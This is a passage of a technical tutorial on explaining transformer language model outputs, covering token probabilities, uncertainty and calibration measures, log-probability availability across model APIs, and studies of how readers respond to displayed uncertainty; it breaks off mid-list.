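# Explaining the outputs of transformer language models: uncertainty, feature importance, contrastive explanations and token highlighting

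## What is explained, and what a practitioner can see

Explaining a language model's output means saying, in terms a person can follow, why the model produced that text. A language model takes in a prompt, such as a question, a document or half a sentence, and writes what comes next. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation of a single output a local explanation, and an explanation of how the model works overall a global one. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular wrong answer needs a local explanation.

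Zhao and colleagues describe two audiences for explanations. End users want to know how far they can trust an answer, while researchers and developers want a debugging aid that helps them find biases, risks and weak spots. A practitioner, meaning someone who builds, tests or maintains a system based on a language model, usually wants the debugging aid. Language models have too many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for anyone to find the reason for an output by reading them. LLaMA-2, which is not large by today's standards, has up to 70 billion. Uncertainty estimates, feature importance and contrastive explanations offer partial answers, and all three start from the way a model picks its next word.

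### From a prompt to the next token

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts transformers by whether they have an encoder, a decoder or both. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a text in both directions at once and suit comprehension tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is positive. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 predict each piece of text from the pieces before it and suit dialogue and code. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 are used for translation and summaries. The distinction matters because researchers tried out many explanation methods on BERT-style classifiers, which make one choice among a few labels, while a model that writes a paragraph has to choose each piece of text from a whole vocabulary.

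A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. The model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives each position in the text a set of weights over itself and the earlier positions, then combines information from those positions according to the weights. This is how information about "keys" can reach the end of "The keys to the cabinet", where the model has to produce a verb.

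At the end of the stack the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, and the vocabulary holds V tokens, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. The difference z_a − z_b equals the logarithm of p_a / p_b. Programs mostly store the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, which is 0 for a token with probability 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely.

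In the last step, the software chooses a token, either by always taking the most probable one or by sampling at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. A low temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn, and a high one makes the others more likely. The chosen token is added to the text and the whole computation runs again, so an early mistake stays in the text and every later token depends on it.

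### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model receives the words "The keys to the cabinet" and computes the probabilities below. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.45 | −0.80 |
| are | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| were | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| in | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| everything else together | 0.06 | |

The model writes "is". That is wrong, because the verb has to agree with "keys".

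"Is" was only slightly more probable than "are". Their logits differ by 0.12, and if the software sampled from these probabilities, it would choose "are" about 40 times in 100. The plural verbs "are" and "were" together have a probability of 0.45, the same as "is", so the most probable word is singular even though the singular is not favoured overall. Some of the spread has nothing to do with grammar, since "in" would also be a good continuation ("The keys to the cabinet in the hall are missing").

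### Three questions about one output

An uncertainty estimate describes the model's confidence, meaning how it spread its probability. A probability of 0.45 for "is" suggests that someone should review the output before a customer sees it, but doesn't show what went wrong.

Feature importance methods give each input token an attribution score, a number for how much that token contributed to the output. A high score for "cabinet" would suggest a familiar error, in which the model makes the verb agree with the nearest noun instead of the subject.

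People who ask why the model wrote "is" usually mean why it wrote "is" when it should have written "are". A contrastive explanation addresses that question by explaining why the model produced its actual output, the target, rather than a specific alternative, the foil. The answer can differ from plain feature importance. The word "The" may get a high importance score for "is" because it makes any verb more likely at this point, but if it helps "are" just as much, it doesn't explain the mistake.

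Token highlighting, which colours words according to a score, is the usual way to display any of these results. The colouring adds no evidence to the score. Text coloured from random numbers will look as authoritative as any other, so readers need to know which score the colours represent and how it was computed. Only trials with practitioners can show whether the results help them in their work.

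### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other, because faithfulness depends on the model and plausibility depends on the reader.

The high score for "cabinet" could be a plausible but false explanation. Most readers would accept it, because people make the same slip when they write in a hurry, but the model may have favoured "is" only because "is" is very common after noun phrases of all kinds, in which case "cabinet" had little influence. Experiments have also produced the opposite case, where a correct explanation would convince nobody. Zhao and colleagues describe work by Feng and colleagues (2018), who deleted words from the input of a question-answering model and measured its confidence. In one instance,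 confidence in the answer "Colorado Springs experiments" rose after the deletion, although a human reader would find it a nonsensical answer to the shortened question. A correct explanation of the model's behaviour would credit the remaining words.

Palikhe and colleagues argue that the size and architecture of language models widen the gap between how convincing an explanation is and how accurately it describes what happened inside the model. They infer this from the models' design and do not measure it, but two common practices lend it some support. One is displaying attention weights, which look like a record of what was relevant to the model's output. Zhao and colleagues report an extensive debate over whether these weights are suitable as explanations. The other is asking the model why it wrote "is". The model generates its reply through the same token-by-token process that produced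 the mistake, and the reply's fluency is not evidence that it describes the earlier computation.

User preference can reflect how plausible an explanation seems and how well it is laid out, but it does not show whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Palikhe and colleagues report that the developers of TransSHAP, a method that scores the words of a tweet for their effect on a sentiment classifier, compared it with the older method LIME by user preference. To test faithfulness, researchers have to intervene in the model or its input, for instance by deleting the high-scoring words and checking whether the output changes.

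### What each technique needs

How much of this a practitioner can do depends on their access to the model. Some models return only text. Others also return log-probabilities through an API, the interface that programs use to send requests to each other. Full access includes the weights, the model's stored parameters, which are needed to compute gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. Zhao and colleagues write the simplest gradient score for input x_j as the partial derivative ∂f(x)/∂x_j, where f is the model's prediction function.

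| Technique | Text only | With log-probabilities | With weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimate | Run the prompt many times and count how often the answers agree | Read the probability of each output token from one run | Read the full distribution over the vocabulary at every step |
| Feature importance | Delete a word and see whether the output changes | Delete a word and measure how far the probability of the output moves | Compute gradients for all input tokens together |
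| Contrastive explanation | Edit the prompt until "is" turns into "are" | Compare target and foil, if the API returns both | Compute gradients of the difference between the two logits |

Erasure means deleting or masking part of the input and measuring the change in the output. It works at every level of access, but it is coarser when the practitioner sees only the generated text. For example, suppose deleting "cabinet" lowers the probability of "is" from 0.45 to 0.42 while "are" stays at 0.40. A model that always picks the most probable token still writes "is", so a practitioner with only the text sees no change.

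Repeated sampling can recover the missing probabilities, but it takes many runs. With 100 runs of the example, there is roughly a 30% chance that "are" appears at least as often as "is". Separating their probabilities, 0.40 and 0.45, by two standard errors takes nearly 1,400 runs. One request with log-probabilities returns both directly.

Even when an API returns log-probabilities, they may be incomplete. If it returns only the chosen token's log-probability, −0.80, the practitioner can work out that "is" had a probability of 0.45 and that the other tokens shared the remaining 0.55. The practitioner can't tell whether that 0.55 belonged to one close alternative or was spread over thousands of unlikely tokens, and so can't identify the alternative that a contrastive explanation needs.

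### Which models return log-probabilities

Providers of closed models, which customers can reach only through an API, used to share these numbers more freely. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) showed developers how to request the log-probability of every output token, along with up to five likely tokens at each position. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 as its most capable model, does not support log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

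For the rest of the GPT-6 family, the availability of log-probabilities depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Sol does not offer "none", so it cannot return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so they should return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, although the guide does not explicitly promise this. The changelog entry of 17 November 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol does not mention log-probabilities, and the quickest way to find out whether these models return them is to send a trial request.

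A customer may complain about an answer from a product that runs with reasoning on. If the practitioner switches reasoning off to get log-probabilities, they are examining a different run, in which the model may not make the same mistake.

Some older OpenAI models have also failed to return log-probabilities for alternative tokens, according to users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probability of the chosen token. When users requested two or more alternatives, only GPT-5.1 returned them, and the other three produced a server error. A user later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These are users' own tests, and the behaviour evidently changed between posts. A practitioner who hit the error would have seen the 0.45 for "is" but no figure for "are".

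Google seems to have stopped returning log-probabilities in its newer generation of Gemini models. Google's *Content generation parameters* describes a log-probabilities option that returns between 1 and 20 top candidate tokens at each step, and notes that the token the model chooses may not be the top one. In an example from Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, the model labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral, and the option lets a developer see how close the runner-up came. Users of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked until that day now failed with a message that the model did not support log-probabilities. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Someone replied that the service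 was working as intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models", but the thread does not show whether that person works for Google. Reports on the older Gemini 2.5 conflict. J_Kvt still got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a user in the other thread lost them on 2.5 as well.

Anthropic's 2025 guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software library lists log-probabilities as a field that the service ignores. The service also allows only one answer per request, so anyone who estimates uncertainty from repeated samples through this route must send a separate request for each sample. The guide's code example uses Claude Opus 4, so developers using newer Claude models may need to check the current version of the guide.

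Open models, whose weights anyone can download, avoid most of these limits. A practitioner who loads the weights directly has access to the logits, gradients and attention weights. Serving software can restrict some of this access. An answer in the forum thread *Add scores output from TGI* explains that Text Generation Inference, a server program from Hugging Face, returns log-probabilities for output tokens on request but normally not the full set of logits. It also returns log-probabilities for prompt tokens if the operator started the server with the right option. The practitioner can then put "The keys to the cabinet are" into the prompt and read the probability of "are", even if the model would have written a different word.

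When a product runs on a closed model, scores computed from an open model's gradients explain only the open model. Even if both models make the same mistake after "The keys to the cabinet", they may do so for different reasons.

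## Measuring the model's uncertainty about its output

The uncertainty measures that need the least computation reuse probabilities the model produced while writing its answer. Others need extra requests to the model, and those with the most requirements need the model's weights and a set of answers that people have marked right or wrong. No measure checks an answer against the facts, so practitioners need labelled data to find out how well a score predicts errors.

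### One token

The surprisal of a token is its log-probability with the sign reversed:

$$s(t) = -\ln p(t)$$

In the cabinet example "is" had a probability of 0.45, so its surprisal is 0.80 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

Entropy is the average surprisal of all the tokens the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \ln p_i$$

The five rows of the example contribute 0.359, 0.367, 0.150, 0.129 and 0.169 nats, which add up to an entropy of 1.17 nats. Counting "everything else" as one outcome makes this total too low. If 1,000 tokens shared the remaining 0.06 probability equally, the entropy would be 1.59 nats.

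When an API returns only the top tokens, users have to estimate entropy from those tokens. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, took the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat and added an "other" token so that the probabilities summed to 1. They warn that the result probably underestimates the true entropy slightly. Entropies computed from the top 5 tokens are not comparable with those computed from the top 20.

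Entropy, unlike surprisal, depends on how the other 0.55 of the probability was spread. If 1,000 tokens shared it equally, the entropy would be 4.49 nats instead of 1.17. But entropy doesn't depend on which tokens have the probability, so it would be the same if the token at 0.40 were a harmless synonym instead of the correct verb. The list of alternatives is needed to see what the model nearly wrote.

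### From tokens to words and whole answers

A word may consist of several tokens, but readers want one score for it. Suppose the model writes "cabinet" as "cab" with probability 0.30 and then "inet" with probability 0.99. The word's probability is the product of the two, 0.297, and its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Averaging the two probabilities would give 0.645, more than twice the word's actual probability.

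The second piece is nearly certain because few words continue from "cab" there. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* that later pieces of a word had higher average certainty than the first piece in all five models they tested. Averaging over the pieces therefore overstates the model's certainty about words that the tokenizer splits. Entropies are harder to combine because a word's entropy depends on every path the model could have taken, and the API lists alternatives only along the path it took. The entropy at the first piece is a workable substitute because that piece mostly determines the word.

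The same multiplication extends to a whole answer. If answer s has N tokens and x is the prompt, then

$$\ln P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where s_<i stands for the tokens before position i. Suppose a customer-service model writes "Refunds take five working days", with these invented probabilities:

| Refunds | take | five | working | days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

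The product is 0.36, the probability of this exact wording. It falls as answers get longer, whether or not they get worse: twenty words at 0.95 each also have a product of 0.36. The usual correction is to average the log-probabilities, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities:

$$\bar{p} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right)$$

This gives 0.81 for the refund answer and 0.95 for the twenty-word one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that it has little theoretical justification. The correction also hides isolated doubts. If one word in fifty has a probability of 0.40 and the others have 0.98, the geometric mean is 0.96. The minimum, 0.40 in both cases, shows the doubt but doesn't measure the rest of the answer.

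None of these scores shows which word was uncertain. Here it was "five", the one word a customer would rely on. If the 0.40 had belonged to "working" because the model had split its probability between "working days" and "business days", all three scores would be the same even though no fact would be in doubt.

In *GENUINE*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) try to give important words more weight. They parse each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations and train a neural network to combine token scores along the tree. They compare measures by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The largest improvement they report is an AUROC 29% higher than that of methods based on semantic entropy, described below. The method needs labelled answers for training.

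Formatting also affects averages. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits had higher average certainty than word-like tokens in every model. A bulleted list can therefore score higher than the same content in plain sentences.

### Asking the model

When an API returns no log-probabilities, as with GPT-6 Astra, a practitioner can still prompt the model to rate its confidence in its answer, either as a percentage or as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". A third method, P(True), does need log-probabilities, because the practitioner asks the model whether the answer is correct and reads the probability of the token "true". Each method requires one short extra request.

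The confidence a model reports in an answer depends on who appears to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. The models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own, by an average of 15.8 percentage points when measured with P(True), 18.1 when expressed as a percentage and 26.8 when expressed as a phrase. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

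Pasting the answer into a new user message before asking for the model's confidence reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Each question had four options and only one could be right, so confidence across the options should total 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

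Using hedges such as "probably" or "I think" to gauge a model's uncertainty takes no extra computation because they are already in the answer. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models use each hedge at a consistent level of confidence, across 13 models and 11 datasets. The study estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many did not contradict it. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a hedge on one set of questions predicted the confidence behind it on similar questions with an average error of 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 on a different task.

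The hedges were also close together on the confidence scale. Models seemed to rank them consistently across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between tasks dropped from 0.88 to 0.27 when the unhedged sentences were excluded. A hedge is weak evidence of doubt, and whether it is "probably" or "I think" adds little information.

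### Agreement among sampled answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. Comparing them word for word overstates the disagreement, because "five working days" and "it takes 5 business days" count as different answers. Semantic entropy (Farquhar et al.) groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they disagree.

1. Sample M answers to the same prompt at a temperature high enough to let them vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers at temperature 1.
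2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. A second language model judges whether each of the two answers implies the other, given the question. If both implications hold, the answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1:

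$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \tilde{P}(c \mid x) = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} P(c' \mid x)}$$

4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} \tilde{P}(c \mid x) \ln \tilde{P}(c \mid x)$$

If log-probabilities are unavailable, the practitioner uses the share of answers in each group instead of the rescaled probability. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version performs about as well.

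Suppose ten replies about refunds are all worded differently. Six mean five working days, three mean ten and one means fourteen. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the discrete semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. Treating every wording as a separate outcome gives an entropy of 2.30 nats. If all ten replies meant five days, that figure would still be 2.30, but the semantic entropy would be 0.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now old, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the exact figures.

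For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, then sampled three new answers to each question and measured how well these agreed with the claim. Checking one paragraph this way can take dozens of requests.

The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model was asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, some of its answers were "1 October 1998" and others only "1998". The method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. A bigger limitation is that sampling detects only errors that vary between samples. If the model has learned a wrong refund period, all ten answers will agree and the semantic entropy will be 0.

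### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. The activations at one position in one layer form a list of numbers h, the hidden state. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{right} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

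The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled answers. The trained probe needs very little compute, but it requires an open model.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared probes with scores that take less compute, testing Fanar1-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B on three question sets. A probe on the last token of the answer had a higher AUROC than the mean log-probability in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. The gain was largest for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where the probe reached 0.794 and the mean log-probability 0.591. The gain was negligible for Gemma3-12B on TriviaQA (0.810 against 0.806).

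Farquhar and colleagues' probe did worse. Its average AUROC was 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and it deteriorated when the training questions came from a different dataset. A probe is worth trying when a product's users keep asking similar questions and someone has already labelled several hundred answers. It is a poor choice for a new product whose users may ask anything.

### When probability and correctness come apart

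A low probability often means only that the model had several good ways to continue. In the cabinet example, "in" was a good continuation with a probability of only 0.04. The first word of an answer is often uncertain because "Yes", "Certainly" and "Refunds" could all open the same reply.

High probability doesn't guarantee truth either, because a model can learn a common misconception from its training text and assign it high probability. In tests by Zhou, Medina and Chawla, the mean log-probability had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.81 on TriviaQA, but only between 0.55 and 0.60 on TruthfulQA.

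False information in the prompt can have the same effect. The same researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages of 3,000 questions to contain plausible errors. On questions that a model mostly got right with no passage and mostly got wrong with the false one, its uncertainty stayed low or fell, measured on the most confident tokens of each answer, even though the passage conflicted with what the model had answered before. This is a serious weakness for products that retrieve documents and add them to the prompt, because an outdated refund policy can produce a wrong answer with a low uncertainty score.

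Token probabilities also don't describe how likely events are in the world. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin. Both answered "heads" in all ten runs, with a probability close to 1. For a die roll, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, and specifying a fair die lowered it only to 0.92. "Heads" and "4" are valid replies, and the probabilities correctly describe how likely the model is to produce them, but they would badly mislead anyone who read them as forecasts of the coin or die.

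### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Checking this takes many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. The table below uses invented numbers and sorts 1,000 answers into three bins by confidence.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
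|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 700 | 560 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

This model is overconfident in every bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here M is the number of bins, B_m is the set of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in a bin that are right, and conf is their average confidence. For the table, the ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.13.

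A low ECE does not make a score useful. The model was right 74% of the time, so a score of 0.74 for every answer would have an ECE of 0 and would not help anyone find the errors. AUROC has the opposite gap, since it measures only the order of the scores and stays the same if every score is halved. The Brier score is sensitive to both problems. It is the average squared difference between the confidence f_i and the outcome o_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

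$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

### What post-training does to calibration

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. This usually begins with instruction tuning on example conversations and often continues with methods that make preferred answers more likely, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO).

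Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested each base model, its post-trained version, and the post-trained version with the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. They used the probability the model assigned to each answer letter as the confidence score.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE, chat |
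|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. The average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with post-training and to 0.22 with the chat template.

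Asking the model for its confidence did not solve the problem. With the chat template, the ECE was between 0.11 and 0.65 for P(True) and between 0.41 and 0.71 for stated percentages. Tian and colleagues (2023) had found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in post-trained models. The newer test was hard because the model had to give its confidence in each of the four options separately, including the three wrong ones.

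*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence on open-ended questions by sampling 50 answers per question, grouping them by meaning and taking the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many post-trained models were overconfident.

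Their explanation is that pre-training penalises a base model according to the surprisal of the actual text. A model that assigns 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time can reduce the penalty by lowering that probability, and training tends to find such easy improvements. Methods that reward preferred answers don't create the same pressure towards calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

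Researchers disagree about which training stage harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, in one family of Mistral models, the version with instruction tuning alone stayed fairly well calibrated but the DPO version did not. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning across several open models, regardless of the tuning data.

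*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a related skill, producing random answers in requested proportions. For OLMo-2, the distance between the requested and actual proportions (0 is a perfect match) grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a final round of reinforcement learning. These studies used different tasks and measures, which may explain why they disagree. Preference training seems harmful in both studies that isolated it, and instruction tuning seems harmful in most of the studies but not all.

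Some training methods can reduce this damage. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for other tokens, reduced calibration error in the 2025 study with almost no loss of accuracy. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that improved calibration on maths and multiple-choice questions by using the model's own token-level confidence as a reward. Customers of a closed model can't retrain it in these ways, but they can correct its scores afterwards.

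Reasoning before answering also affects calibration. On maths problems, the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested became underconfident when they reasoned step by step, because many sampled answers were wrong even though the most common answer was almost always right. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school-level problems and overconfident on competition problems. Calibration results obtained without reasoning therefore don't carry over to a product that uses it.

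### What token certainty tracks

A score can separate right answers from wrong ones just because it separates easy questions from hard ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the second question is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question, so the score can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

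They tested both abilities in two Qwen3 models, two Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS-20B, on competition maths (AIME 2024 and 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Two of their four scores were the negative of the entropy and the log-probability of the most likely token. The other two look further down the ranking. With K tokens ordered from the most likely, p_0, to the least likely, p_{K−1}, they are

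$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\ln p_j, \qquad \text{logit gap} = \ln p_0 - \ln p_{K-1}$$

Both scores rise when the lower-ranked tokens become very unlikely. With K = 20, a practitioner can compute them from an API that returns the top 20 log-probabilities. The researchers averaged each score over the whole response, including the reasoning.

| Score | Right against wrong answers to one question | Easier against harder questions |
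|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

The second column is an AUROC. The third is the chance that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average certainty. All four scores were better at ranking questions this way than at picking out right answers, and the two most familiar scores barely beat guessing within a question. Performance also depended on the model, with the logit gap scoring 0.674 within questions for Qwen3-8B but only 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B.

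Part of the difference comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which are easy to rank. Without these questions, the logit gap's figure for ranking questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666 and was no longer statistically clearly higher than the within-question figure.

Scores from the first 1,000 or so tokens of a response were enough to rank questions by difficulty, but they were almost no help in predicting whether a particular answer would be right. Scores from the end of the response predicted correctness better, though even those from the final-answer tokens reached an AUROC of only 0.633. The researchers used early certainty to decide how many answers to sample and late certainty to weight the votes among them. Compared with a majority vote over 256 answers, this cut generated tokens by 82.4% and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%.

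Token certainty is more useful for deciding which questions to send to a person or a stronger model than for choosing between two drafts. The evidence comes from long solutions to exam questions, so it may not apply to a product that writes two-sentence replies.

### Checking a measure on one's own data

Published figures vary so much between models and tasks that they can't replace testing your own model on your own task. The following procedure needs a few hundred labelled answers.

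1. Collect real prompts from the product and generate answers with the exact settings that customers get, including the model version, temperature, reasoning effort and retrieved documents. Save the log-probabilities if the API returns them.
2. Have people mark each answer right or wrong without seeing its score. Two people should mark a shared portion, because a measure can't predict labels that the markers themselves don't agree on.
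3. Compute every affordable measure on the same answers. Include answer length as a baseline. If length predicts errors as well as entropy does, entropy adds little.
4. Calculate the AUROC of each measure, with a confidence interval from repeatedly resampling the questions. If the product will choose between several answers to one question, calculate the AUROC within questions and average it.
5. Work out what the measure would achieve in use. With the 1,000 answers in the calibration table, sending the 300 with the lowest confidence to a reviewer would catch 120 of the 260 errors. A random 300 would catch about 78. The 700 answers that go out unchecked would be 80% right, compared with 74% overall.
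6. Draw up a calibration table. With 100 answers in a bin and 80 of them right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so a few wide bins are better than many narrow ones. If the order of the scores is good but the values are too high, replace each score with the share right in its bin (0.95 would become 0.80) and test the correction on answers that played no part in making it.
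7. Read the wrong answers with the highest confidence. If most of them repeat an outdated document or a common misconception, a different uncertainty measure is unlikely to help, and the practitioner should check the source material instead.
8. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes. Choose any cut-off for review or highlighting on one part of the data and report its results on another.

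## What readers do when uncertainty is displayed

An uncertainty score helps a reader only if it changes what the reader does. Someone who sees "Refunds take five working days" with "five" shaded might look up the refund policy, distrust the whole answer, or assume that the unshaded words are correct. In experiments, displays that improved one outcome often left another unchanged or made it worse, so whether a display seems to help depends on which outcome the researchers measured.

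### Agreement and reliance

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. Many experiments report agreement, the share of cases in which the reader's final answer matches the model's, but agreement can't distinguish good reliance from bad. On a yes-or-no question, a reader who rejects the model's answer gives the opposite one, so

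$$\text{agreement} = (1-q)\,r + q\,w, \qquad \text{accuracy} = (1-q)\,r + q\,(1-w)$$

where q is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, r is how often readers accept its right answers and w is how often they accept its wrong ones.

Suppose half the answers are wrong, and readers accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. They then agree with the model 80% of the time, and their accuracy in judging its answers is 60%. A warning that lowers acceptance of wrong answers to 50% reduces agreement to 70% and raises accuracy to 70%. A warning that instead lowers acceptance of right answers to 70% also reduces agreement to 70%, but it lowers accuracy to 50%.

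Studies need to measure verification (checking an answer against another source) and speed separately from accuracy. Readers can check an answer and still get it wrong, or finish quickly because they missed an error.

### Whole answers, reasoning steps and words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three displays on 192 people in the United States. The participants had used language models before, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether spironolactone is an FDA-approved drug for acne (it is not). They saw an answer written in advance by GPT-4o mini, with links to sources and a web search panel beside it. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four groups, one of which saw no uncertainty. The other three saw the same answers with one of these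 displays:

- **Whole answer:** a red bar with one percentage, which the model gave when the researchers asked how uncertain it was.
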